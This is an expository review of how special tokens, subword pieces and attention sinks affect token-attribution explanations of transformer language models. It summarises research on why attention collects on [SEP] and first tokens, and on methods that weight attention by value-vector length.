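# Special tokens, attention sinks and subword pieces as artefacts in explanations of language models

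## Tokens, attention and attribution scores

Token attribution explains one output of a language model by giving each token in the input an attribution score, a number for how much that token contributed to the output. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes the result as one score per input position, with a sign if the method separates tokens that raised the prediction from tokens that lowered it. Software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the text. Developers use these maps to debug models and look for bias.

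Tokens are not the same as words, which makes attention and attribution maps hard to read. The markers at the start and end of an input are tokens, although they match nothing in the text. The tokenizer also often splits long or rare words into several tokens. These markers and word fragments get scores like any other token, sometimes very large ones, and it is not obvious what those scores mean.

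### From text to tokens

Suppose a classifier built on BERT sorts medical notes by type of illness, and its input is "the doctor treated his ailments". Google released BERT in 2018, and most of the early research on attribution in language models used it. BERT's tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. The vocabulary includes the first four words of the input but not "ailments", so the tokenizer splits that word into the pieces ai, ##lm and ##ents, an example from *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021). The mark ## means that a piece continues a word. A piece may not have the meaning it seems to have. In *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024) point out that "hitchhiking" becomes hitch, ##hi and ##king, and that ##king has no connection with kings.

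The tokenizer then adds a special token at each end:

[CLS] · the · doctor · treated · his · ai · ##lm · ##ents · [SEP]

The five words have become nine tokens, only four of which are whole words. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and then works with these nine vectors. The architecture treats "doctor", ##lm and [SEP] in the same way.

[CLS] stands for "classification". In the usual design, the classifier computes its answer from the final vector at the [CLS] position alone, so that position has to gather whatever the answer needs from the other eight positions. *Learning to Explain* (2026) calls it a "natural aggregation point" for this reason. Zafar and colleagues instead averaged the final vectors of their encoder and classified from the average. [SEP] marks the end of a text. For tasks with two texts, such as a question and a passage, *Pretrained Transformers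 for Text Ranking* (2020) gives the order as [CLS], first text, [SEP], second text, [SEP]. Padding tokens, which BERT writes as [PAD], fill short inputs up to a common length so that a computer can process many inputs at once. The software normally blocks attention to padding tokens.

Models that generate text have a different set. A beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token opens the input, and an end-of-sequence (EOS) token closes it. A model also generates EOS itself when its answer is complete, so EOS can be the output that an attribution method has to explain. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), in *Inseq*, a software library for attribution, show such a case. The model Flan-T5 receives the question whether 3 + 3 equals 6, generates "yes", and then generates EOS, a step that may depend on the "yes" it has just produced. Chat models add further tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends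 and whether it belongs to the system instructions, the user or the assistant. Practice varies between model families:

| Model family | Special tokens in an ordinary input |
|---|---|
| BERT | [CLS] at the start, [SEP] after each text |
| RoBERTa | a start token in place of [CLS], an end token in place of [SEP] |
| T5 and Flan-T5 | EOS at the end, no BOS |
| GPT-2 | none by default; an end-of-text token separated documents in training |
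| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | BOS at the start; Llama 3's chat versions also mark each speaker and the end of each turn |
| Qwen2.5 | no BOS; the chat versions mark the start and end of each turn |

### Attention and the residual stream

All these models are transformers, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced. A transformer keeps a running vector at each position, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, with information about its position, and every layer adds something to it. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) divides what layer $\ell$ adds at position $t$ into the outputs of several attention heads and the output of a feedforward network:

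$$r_t^{(\ell)} = r_t^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{j} a_{t,j}^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)}$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream, each $a$ comes from one attention head, and $m$ comes from the feedforward network, which processes each position separately. Only the attention heads move information between positions.

A head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value vector for that position. To update position $t$, it compares the query at $t$ with the key at each position $i$ and turns the results into attention weights:

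$$\alpha_{ti} = \operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad a_t = \Big(\sum_i \alpha_{ti}\, v_i\Big) W_O$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is another learned matrix that converts the result to the size of the residual stream. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each number and divides each result by their total. If the comparisons with three positions give 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

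The weights always sum to one, so a head must assign all its weight even when nothing in the input is relevant. In trained models, much of that weight then collects on attention sinks, typically [SEP] or the first token. A weight is only part of what a position contributes, because the head adds the weight times the value vector. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector close to zero therefore changes almost nothing.

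In BERT, every position can attend to every other. Generative models block attention to later positions, so every position can attend to the first token, but only the last position can attend to the last token. They predict the next token at the last position, where a final matrix converts the residual stream into one number, or logit, for each vocabulary entry. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

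### Four families of attribution methods

The standard small version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so the nine-token example produces 144 tables of 81 attention weights each. *Attention-based* methods condense these tables into one score per token. The simplest method averages the weights from [CLS] to each token over the heads of the last layer. Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, combines the tables of successive layers to follow attention back to the input. These methods are appealing because a transformer computes the weights anyway, so the scores take almost no extra computation. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) argues that they do not directly measure a token's causal influence on the output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers generally consider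 raw weights an unfaithful explanation, and describes newer variants that also use the value vectors.

*Gradient-based* methods compute how fast the output would change if each number in a token's embedding changed slightly. BERT-base has 768 numbers per embedding, so the method must then combine 768 derivatives into one score, for instance by taking the length of the gradient vector or its dot product with the embedding. These scores can be misleading because a gradient describes the function only very close to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the method gives $x$ a score of zero, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

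Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$. The baseline is a reference input that stands for absent information, such as embeddings made of zeros:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores satisfy completeness, meaning that they add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output on the real input and on the baseline. If the medical classifier gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on the sentence and 0.2 on the baseline, the nine scores sum to 0.7. The scores for the words then sum to 0.7 minus whatever goes to [CLS] and [SEP].

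*Propagation* methods, also known as decomposition methods, start with the output score and distribute it backwards through the network. In layer-wise relevance propagation, each layer uses a rule to divide the relevance of its outputs among its inputs, keeping the total constant from layer to layer. Attention and normalisation make such rules hard to design. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) lists the non-linear parts of transformers as a continuing difficulty for methods that try to preserve the total. Sundararajan and colleagues make the more basic objection that two networks that compute exactly the same function can receive different scores. This is a serious defect if the aim is to explain the function, but it matters less if the aim is to explain how one particular network arrived at its output.

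*Perturbation* methods change the input and observe the output. Occlusion removes one token at a time and takes the fall in the output as that token's score. The removed token usually has to be replaced with something, such as a zero vector, a padding token or a mask token. Removing single tokens misses cases where either of two words would supply the same information. Shapley values, an idea from game theory, deal with this by averaging the effect of adding a token over all the orders in which the tokens could be added. Nine tokens have only 512 subsets, but the number doubles with each further token, so the popular implementation SHAP samples subsets. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025) considers perturbation better than gradients at finding which features are necessary or sufficient for a change in the output. Perturbation's weakness is that the altered text may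 be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone.

Attribution methods can satisfy completeness and still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, whose output rises from 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$ to 1 at the input $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the straight path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each variable half the credit, because the output stays at 0 unless both variables change from their baseline values. The researchers concede that a preference for either answer is "somewhat subjective".

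### Faithfulness, plausibility and deletion tests

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would contain no information about how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement.

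Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness applies directly to special tokens. A heat map that ranks [SEP] highest looks wrong to almost everyone, but this only makes it implausible. Hiding [SEP] makes the map more convincing without changing its faithfulness. The same caution applies to explanations that learn from people. *Learning to Explain* trains a small network to convert BERT's attention patterns around [CLS] into scores that match the words human annotators marked as important. A good match is evidence that the scores are plausible.

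The usual check on faithfulness is a deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring tokens and measures how far the output falls. Zafar and colleagues removed tokens in order of score until the model's prediction changed, then recorded how much of the text they had removed. For a BERT classifier of film reviews, the average was 15 per cent with SHAP scores and 39 per cent with integrated gradients. On medical abstracts the two were almost level, at 25 and 26 per cent. SHAP also computes its scores by removing tokens, which may explain some of its lead on the film reviews. A companion test, sufficiency, keeps only the highest-scoring tokens and measures how much of the output remains. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to six large models.

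Deletion tests have the same weakness as perturbation methods because both feed the model damaged text. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to mathematical axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that separated the effects of damaged data, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method.

### What "artefact" can mean

An attribution score on a special token or a word fragment may reflect the model, the attribution method or the tokenizer. Researchers often call such scores artefacts, whichever of the three they reflect.

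A token's score may misrepresent how much the token contributes to the model's prediction. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) examined a BERT model fine-tuned for a specific task and found relatively large attention weights between [SEP] and the other tokens. Integrated gradients, computed on the attention weights, attributed very little of the prediction to those connections. Using the attention weights to measure contribution would therefore have overrated [SEP].

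A score may also be right about the model but carry no information about the text. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) observes that [CLS] corresponds to no word and that its position has no meaning. Yet a classifier that takes its answer from [CLS] depends on that position for every input. A high score there can correctly reflect how the developers connected the classifier, but it gives a doctor reading a note no reason to look at any part of it.

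Finally, a score may depend on an arbitrary choice, such as how to merge subword pieces. Suppose a method gives "doctor" 0.4 and the pieces of "ailments" (ai, ##lm and ##ents) 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. Adding the piece scores gives "ailments" 0.6, so it ranks as the most important word in the sentence. Averaging them, as Zafar and colleagues did for their readers, gives it 0.2, so it ranks below "doctor". The model's computation is the same either way. The choice of baseline or filler can affect scores in the same way.

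A better method can correct a score that is wrong about the model, but if a score depends on the merging rule, researchers should state the rule and check the result with another one. Studies of attention often leave out special tokens, but this is safe only if those tokens do not affect the output. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) warned in *A Primer in BERTology* that if attention to special tokens does matter when the model runs, conclusions based only on attention between words are unwarranted.

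## Why attention collects on separators and first tokens

Attention sinks appear in almost every transformer that uses softmax attention. Researchers described them in BERT in 2019, and Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues introduced the name in 2023 for the heavy attention that generative models give to their first tokens. Most evidence suggests that a sink gives an attention head somewhere to put its weight when the head has no useful information to add. Some sinks also have other functions, but attention weights alone are not enough to identify them.

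### The first findings, in BERT

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, each with two paragraphs and at most 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the two [SEP] tokens, which would have received about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. Many heads in the early layers favoured [CLS] instead, and heads in the last layers favoured full stops and commas. A second version of BERT, trained on lower-case text, showed a similar pattern, so the result was not specific to one training run. Clark and colleagues pointed out that [CLS] and [SEP] occur in every input and are never masked in training, and that full stops and commas are the most common tokens in the data after "the".

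Clark and colleagues speculated that a head attends to [SEP] when its usual function does not apply. They called this a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. In one head in layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, and the head finds the right verb 87 per cent of the time. In the same head, words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues preferred this explanation to the possibility that [SEP] gathers a summary of the passage, which other positions then read. If it did, [SEP] should attend widely over the passage, but in the heads that attend to [SEP], the [SEP] tokens put more than 90 per cent of their attention on [SEP] tokens.

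They tested the idea with gradients. BERT learns by predicting masked words, and Clark and colleagues computed how fast the loss on that task changes with each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for that attention become very small. The formula for a head's output explains what such a gradient measures. If $L$ is the loss and each weight can change on its own, then

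$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ti}} = (v_i W_O)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_t}$$

The gradient is small if the value vector $v_i$ is short, or if the later layers are insensitive to its direction. Either way, slightly more or less attention to [SEP] would hardly change the output. The test covers only small changes, so it does not predict what would happen if [SEP] disappeared and its weight moved to the words.

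In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied BERT after fine-tuning it on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. A vertical stripe in an attention map means that many positions attend to the same token. The researchers had expected stripes on nouns, verbs or negations that mattered for the task, but for every task they found them almost exclusively on [CLS] in the earlier layers and on [SEP] in the later ones. After fine-tuning, a few heads attended more to nouns, direct objects or negations, but these weights were negligible compared with those on the special tokens. The researchers concluded that the stripes come from BERT's original training and not from reasoning about the task. If the same holds for a classifier of medical notes, a stripe on [SEP] does not provide evidence about a patient's illness.

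Attention to special tokens can be much lower when the text is not English prose. Sharma and Fard (2022), in *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, trained a BERT model from scratch on Java code. Average attention to [CLS] and [SEP] ranged from 0 to 0.10, compared with 0 to 0.6 in Clark and colleagues' English data. The names of variables, classes and other program elements received 30 to 45 per cent of the attention in most layers. Code punctuation, such as semicolons and braces, came second, except in the last layer, where it received more attention than the names.

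Part of the gap may arise because Sharma and Fard divided the attention on [SEP] by the number of times it occurred. With two [SEP] tokens per input, the undivided figure would still be no more than 0.20. Semicolons and braces occur throughout Java code, so they may serve some of the same function as [SEP] does in English. This remains a guess because Sharma and Fard did not measure these tokens' value vectors. Their result still suggests that how strongly a model attends to [SEP] depends on its training data as well as its architecture.

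### Why a head needs somewhere to put its weight

Many heads have a narrow function, such as linking an object to its verb, so at most positions they have nothing to find, but their weights must still sum to one. Suppose a head can attend to four content tokens and a sink, and none of the content tokens matches the current query. The query–key comparison gives 0 for each content token and 5 for the sink. Since $e^5 \approx 148.4$ and $e^0 = 1$, the weights are

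$$\alpha_{\text{sink}} = \frac{148.4}{148.4 + 4} \approx 0.974, \qquad \alpha_{\text{content}} \approx 0.0066 \text{ each}$$

Now suppose that the sink's value vector has length 0.05 and the content tokens' value vectors have length 1. The weighted sum is longest when all five vectors point the same way, and even then its length is only

$$0.974 \times 0.05 + 0.026 \times 1 \approx 0.075$$

The head adds almost nothing to the residual stream, although it puts 97 per cent of its attention on one token. Without that sink, each of the four content tokens would get a weight of 0.25, and the head would add a blend of four irrelevant tokens to the residual stream. The weighted sum of their value vectors could be as long as 1, and its length would still be 0.5 if the vectors were at right angles to one another.

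A head with a sink can still attend strongly to a relevant token. If the comparison with one content token rises from 0 to 8, that token's weight becomes 0.95 and the sink's weight falls to 0.05. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head of this sort in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to BOS. In the plotted example, BOS had the shortest value vector of any token and the apostrophe had the longest.

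### Large activations and small value vectors

Generative models usually have their main sink at the first position. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) traced how it works in Llama 3 8B. From about the second layer on, the residual stream vector at the first position is far longer than those at other positions, because a few of its entries, called massive activations, become extremely large. The key and value vectors there are nevertheless much shorter than average.

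This is possible because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each attention layer. The few very large numbers then dominate the rescaled vector, and all its other numbers shrink. The learned key and value matrices convert this unusual vector into a short value vector and a key that points in an unusual direction. The direction of the key matters because the query–key comparison depends on lengths and on an angle:

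$$q_t \cdot k_1 = \lVert q_t \rVert \, \lVert k_1 \rVert \cos\theta$$

Gu and colleagues found that the product of the query and key lengths was comparatively small for the first position, but the cosine between query and key was much larger than for other positions. Queries from throughout the text point in roughly the same direction as the first key. That key therefore acts as a bias, a number that raises the first position's score regardless of the text, like the 5 in the worked example.

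Gu and colleagues measured sinks by averaging the attention that a position receives in each head. The sink rate is the share of heads where this average exceeds 0.3. For the first position of Llama 3 8B, the rate was 99 per cent on ordinary text and 91 per cent on random tokens. Training the model for chat left the rate at 99 per cent. Even Pythia-14M, with only 14 million parameters, had sinks.

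### How training produces and moves sinks

Gu and colleagues also trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters each, and changed one condition at a time. In the standard run of 20,000 steps, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the final sink rate was 18 per cent. Lower learning rates delayed and weakened the sinks. The sinks disappeared when the researchers sharply cut the amount of data but kept the number of steps the same. The team also varied weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. The sink rate was 15 per cent with no penalty and 41 per cent with a fairly strong one. Still stronger penalties damaged the model and removed the sinks. Sinks formed with every type of positional encoding (the information a model receives about token order) and also without any.

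A sink can form on a token with no meaningful connection to the text, and changing the training data can move it. When every training sequence began with a random token, the sink stayed at the first position and grew stronger, with a sink rate of 27 per cent. When the first two tokens were random, the sink moved to the second position, where the rate was 14 per cent, compared with 2 per cent at the first. When the same token always came second or third, the sink formed on that token.

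Another experiment tested whether a sink's value vector has to contribute anything to a head's output. Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key that belonged to no token, and fixed its value vector at zero. The extra key became a sink in 73 per cent of heads, and the sink on the first token vanished. The model's loss was 3.72, against 3.73 for the ordinary model. Adding a learned value vector without a key had almost no effect on the sink rate. They then replaced the zero vector with longer and longer fixed vectors. With the longest of one type, only 1.5 per cent of heads used the extra key as a sink, and 26 per cent used the first token again. In these small models, attention tended to collect where it added almost nothing to the head's output.

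Softmax is a large part of the cause. Gu and colleagues replaced it with a sigmoid function, which weights each token independently, between 0 and 1, so the weights need not sum to one. The sink rate fell to 0.4 per cent, and the loss was slightly lower, at 3.70. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their total to make them sum to one, the sink rate rose to 30 per cent. In models with a billion parameters, the sink rate was 45 per cent with softmax and 2.5 per cent with the sigmoid, though the sigmoid model's loss was slightly higher, at 3.10 against 3.07.

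### Sinks as a limit on mixing

Barbero and colleagues ask what a model gains from having so many idle heads. Each attention layer mixes information from different positions. After many layers, or over a long text, the vectors at different positions can become so similar that the model loses the distinctions between tokens. To study this, the researchers considered how much the final vector at position $j$ changes when the embedding at position $i$ changes slightly. For a model with $L$ layers, they proved an upper limit, which in the notation used above is

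$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial r_j^{(L)}}{\partial r_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}$$

The sum runs over every route from $i$ to $j$ through the layers. Each $\bar\alpha$ is the attention weight on one step of the route, summed over the heads, with an extra term where the route stays at the same position. $C$ caps how much any layer can magnify a change. The proof leaves out changes in the attention weights. Attention to a sink takes weight away from routes between text tokens, which lowers the limit.

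An upper limit shows that sinks can restrain mixing, but not that they arise for this reason, so Barbero and colleagues looked at trained models. In Gemma 7B, they changed a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", and compared the vectors at every position before and after the change. The change spread much more strongly through the model when the input had no BOS. They also trained models of 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many.

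Larger models also had stronger sinks. With the threshold raised from 0.3 to 0.8, the sink rate was 46 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, 73 per cent in the 70B model and 78 per cent in the 405B model. These results fit the theory, although the three Llama models differ in more than depth. The sigmoid models suggest, however, that a model does not need sinks if its heads have another way to keep their outputs small.

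### Token identity or position

When an input begins with BOS, either the token itself or its position could cause the sink. Two papers from 2026 separate these causes. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, removed BOS from the input, so that an ordinary text token came first. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sink rate at the first position fell only from 94 to 89 per cent. The drop was confined to the first two layers, and from the third layer on the rate was 95 per cent with or without BOS. The sink also largely survived in the smaller Llama 3.2 models, but in Mistral 7B the rate fell from 87 to 2 per cent.

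Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, swapped BOS with the sixteenth token and measured the sink rate at both positions. In a separate experiment without BOS, they forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself in every layer.

| Model | BOS moved to 16th place: sink rate at 1st position | BOS moved to 16th place: sink rate at 16th position | No BOS: sink rate at 16th position | No BOS, 16th token attends only to itself: sink rate at 16th position |
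|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92% | 76% | 1% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89% | 43% | 0% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 17% | 64% | 4% | 15% |
| Qwen2 7B | does not use BOS | does not use BOS | 0% | 51% |
| Pythia 1B | does not use BOS | does not use BOS | 0% | 47% |

Both the BOS token and the first position can cause attention sinks. A BOS token in the middle of a text becomes a sink, and in the Llama models the first position remains a sink even when it holds an ordinary word. In Mistral, the sink depends mostly on BOS.

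The last column points to the reason why the first position is special. Because generative models block attention to later tokens, the first token can attend only to itself and always gives itself a weight of one. Its attention output is a single value vector, while the output at every later position is a blend. Peng and colleagues use a simple model to show why this matters. Suppose that every value vector has length 1 and the same cosine $c$ with some common direction, and that the vectors otherwise point in random directions. If a position gives them weights $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the expected squared length of its output is

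$$c^2 + (1 - c^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

The first position has one weight of 1, so the squared length is 1. At later positions, the head averages several value vectors, and the parts they do not share largely cancel. If $c = 0.5$ and a later position divides its attention equally among 16 tokens, the squared length is $0.25 + 0.75/16 \approx 0.30$, which gives a length of about 0.54. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B without BOS, the attention output had an average length of 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 sixty-four positions later. Feedforward networks in the first two layers then amplify this modest difference into a very long vector, which points in nearly the same direction for every text.

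Kiya and colleagues also tested the theory by giving the models sequences of one repeated token. If all the tokens before a position are identical, averaging their value vectors changes nothing, so the output is still a single value vector. In Llama 3.2 3B, massive activations appeared at every position, but when a different token was inserted near the start, they subsided after it. The effect was consistent in three of the five models and weaker in Mistral and Pythia. It also explains why Gu and colleagues found that the sink rate at the first position of Llama and Mistral models fell to zero on a repeated token, since every position had become an equally good sink. By contrast, when Kiya and colleagues changed the positional encoding of the first key, the sink did not weaken substantially in any of the five models, and in Mistral the sink rate rose from 3 to 15 per cent.

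This mechanism requires a model that blocks attention to later tokens. BERT does not, so the mechanism cannot explain the sinks on [SEP].

Mistral's dependence on BOS is still not well explained. Peng and colleagues attribute it to sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. During training on long texts, BOS falls outside the window, so they think the model never develops a sink based on position. This fits their finding that Mistral's loss fell slightly without BOS, from 2.44 to 2.39, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 2.66 to 2.79. But a sliding window alone does not seem to be enough to prevent a positional sink, because small models that Gu and colleagues trained with sliding windows still formed one at the first position for tokens close enough to attend to it.

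Attention sinks also depend on how BOS is treated during training. Barbero and colleagues trained one small model with BOS fixed in first place and another without BOS. Removing BOS from the first model's input cut the sink rate from 91 per cent to almost zero and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The second model had a sink rate of 65 per cent with or without BOS in the input. Leaving BOS out to get a tidier explanation may therefore ruin some models' predictions, even if it is harmless in others.

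Peng and colleagues also repeated the first token. In Llama 3.2 1B, eight copies of BOS raised the loss from 3.22 to 3.92. Eight copies of the first text token, in an input without BOS, raised it from 3.32 to 3.66. They infer that a sink based on position is more stable than one based on the BOS embedding. The difference may have a simpler explanation. Texts sometimes repeat a word, but the training data may never have contained eight BOS tokens in a row.

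### No-op sinks and broadcast sinks

The evidence so far has mostly concerned no-op sinks, whose value vectors are close to zero. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) show that a broadcast sink, whose value vector has an ordinary length, can produce the same vertical stripe in an attention map. With a broadcast sink, the head adds nearly the same vector to many positions.

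Fesser and colleagues proved how the two differ. Let a sink $s$ receive at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the weight from a group of positions, and let $V_{\max}$ be the length of the longest value vector, measured after multiplication by $W_O$. The head's output at each position is the sink's part plus a remainder from all the other tokens, and the remainder is at most $\varepsilon V_{\max}$ long. If the output is at most $\delta$ long at every position in the group, the sink's value vector must satisfy

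$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

In the earlier example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.026, $\delta$ is 0.075 and $V_{\max}$ is 1, so the limit is about 0.10. The actual length was 0.05. When almost all the weight is on the sink, the other tokens have too little weight to cancel a long value vector, so if the head adds almost nothing, the sink's value vector must be very small. If the vector is not small, the updates at different positions are all close to multiples of it. Researchers can identify the type of sink by measuring the length of its value vector and checking whether the updates share this direction.

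To test the causal role of no-op sinks, Fesser and colleagues trained a single attention head on sequences of 32 random vectors. At some positions the correct response was to leave the residual stream unchanged, and at others the head had to act. The head learned to use the first position as a sink. Positions that needed no change gave it 99 per cent of their attention, and the others gave it 1 per cent. Its value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.9 for ordinary tokens. The researchers then altered the trained head:

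| Change to the head | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0187 |
| Sink's value vector set to zero | 0.0187 |
| Sink's value vector replaced with an ordinary token's | 0.500 |
| Sink removed as a destination for attention | 0.144 |

Setting the sink's value vector to zero made no difference, because it was already almost zero. Removing the sink made the error almost eight times as large, because its attention weight moved to ordinary tokens and their value vectors entered the residual stream. Attribution methods can therefore give a no-op sink different scores without any of them being wrong. A method that multiplies attention weights by value vectors will score the sink near zero, while a method that removes the token can give it a high score because the error rises without it.

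To study broadcast sinks, Fesser and colleagues trained a two-layer model to pick one token in each sequence and add a transformed copy of its vector to every position. Setting the chosen token's value vector to zero in the second layer raised the error from 0.048 to 3.07, while doing the same to another token raised it only to 0.049. When they instead replaced that value vector with the one from a different sequence's chosen token, the output moved close to the original sequence's own tokens with the other sequence's transformed vector added to each, so the sink was carrying information about the input.

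Trained vision models have both types of sink. In DINOv2-G, a large image model, Fesser and colleagues found no-op sinks mainly in the early and middle layers and broadcast sinks mainly in the deeper ones. Setting a broadcast sink's value vector to zero substantially changed the model's later representations. Replacing it with the sink's value vector from another image changed them much less than replacing it with an ordinary value vector, so the broadcast vector seems to have been largely the same for every image in the heads they tested. A broadcast sink can therefore strongly affect the output while carrying little information about the particular input.

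Fesser and colleagues did not test language models. The direct evidence from language models favours no-op sinks. It includes the short value vectors at the first position of Llama 3 8B, the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, and the small models that put their spare attention on a key with a zero value vector. For BERT the evidence is less complete. In layers where a [SEP] token attends only to [SEP] tokens, it cannot be collecting a summary, but it could still broadcast a fixed vector. The small gradients that Clark and colleagues found make broadcasting less likely from layer 5 on.

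Removing BOS does not show whether it is a no-op sink or a broadcast sink, because the loss would rise in either case. A better test would set the sink's value vector to zero in one head of a large language model at a time and measure the change in the output. Without such results, it is unclear what share of sinks in language models broadcast anything.

### Gated attention and other designs

If heads use sinks to stay quiet, a model with another way to silence a head should need fewer of them. Gated attention, which Zihan Qiu and colleagues proposed for language models in 2025, adds a learned gate to each head:

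$$a_t = \Big(g_t \odot \sum_i \alpha_{ti}\, v_i\Big) W_O$$

The model computes the gate $g_t$ from the vector at the current position. Each entry of the gate lies between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. When the gate's entries are close to 0, the head adds almost nothing, wherever it attends. Kiya and colleagues cite Qwen3-Next, which uses this design, and OpenAI's gpt-oss as signs that major developers now want to reduce sinks. One reason to reduce them is that very large activations make it harder to store a model's numbers at low precision.

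Peng and colleagues trained models of about a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, with and without gates, and gave the model without gates extra parameters elsewhere to make the comparison fair. At one learning rate, gates cut the sink rate from 54 to 0.5 per cent and raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 52.3 to 54.6 per cent. The researchers also tried making sinks easier to form by reserving some entries of the residual stream for the first position. This raised the sink rate to 71 per cent, and average accuracy was again 54.6 per cent. The sink rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a model works.

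Removing no-op sinks may also lead to more broadcast sinks. When Fesser and colleagues added gates to a vision model, the average number of no-op sinks per image fell from 0.25 to 0, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. They then added a separate pathway for information that all positions share and a training penalty for carrying it through attention, which reduced broadcast sinks to 0.53. It is not clear whether gates have the same effect in language models. Peng and colleagues' gated model had a sink rate of 0.5 per cent. This rate counts heavy attention to the first position regardless of the value vector, so few heads can have had a broadcast sink there, but it does not cover sinks at other positions.

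Attention maps remain hard to read in models without sinks on special tokens. In a gated model, a head can put most of its weight on an ordinary word while its gate is closed, so the word contributes nothing through that head. This map may mislead readers more than a stripe on [SEP] would, because a highlighted word looks like a sensible explanation.

Some models have an extra key that belongs to no token, so the attention weights on the text sum to less than one and a map of the input leaves out the rest. If the sink in the worked example were such a key, the four content tokens would share less than 3 per cent of the weight. Software that rescaled their weights to sum to one would show each at 25 per cent.

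## Turning attention weights into contributions

Raw attention weights are a poor explanation of a model's output because sinks get high weights whether or not they affect it. Since 2020, researchers have proposed several ways to turn the weights into estimates of how much each token contributes. Most methods lower the scores of separators and end-of-sequence tokens, but by different amounts, because each accounts for a different part of the model's computation.

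### The length of what a head adds

A head's output is a sum with one term for each position it attends to. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed scoring a position by the length of its term instead of by its weight:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ti}\, f(x_i) \rVert = \alpha_{ti}\, \lVert f(x_i) \rVert, \qquad f(x_i) = v_i W_O$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector that enters the layer at position $i$, and $f(x_i)$ is its value vector after multiplication by $W_O$. Suppose a head gives a separator a weight of 0.8 and each of two words a weight of 0.1. If $f(x)$ has length 0.1 for the separator and 1 for each word, the three weighted vectors have lengths 0.08, 0.1 and 0.1. The separator's share falls from 80 per cent to 0.08/0.28, or about 29 per cent, and each word's share rises from 10 to about 36 per cent.

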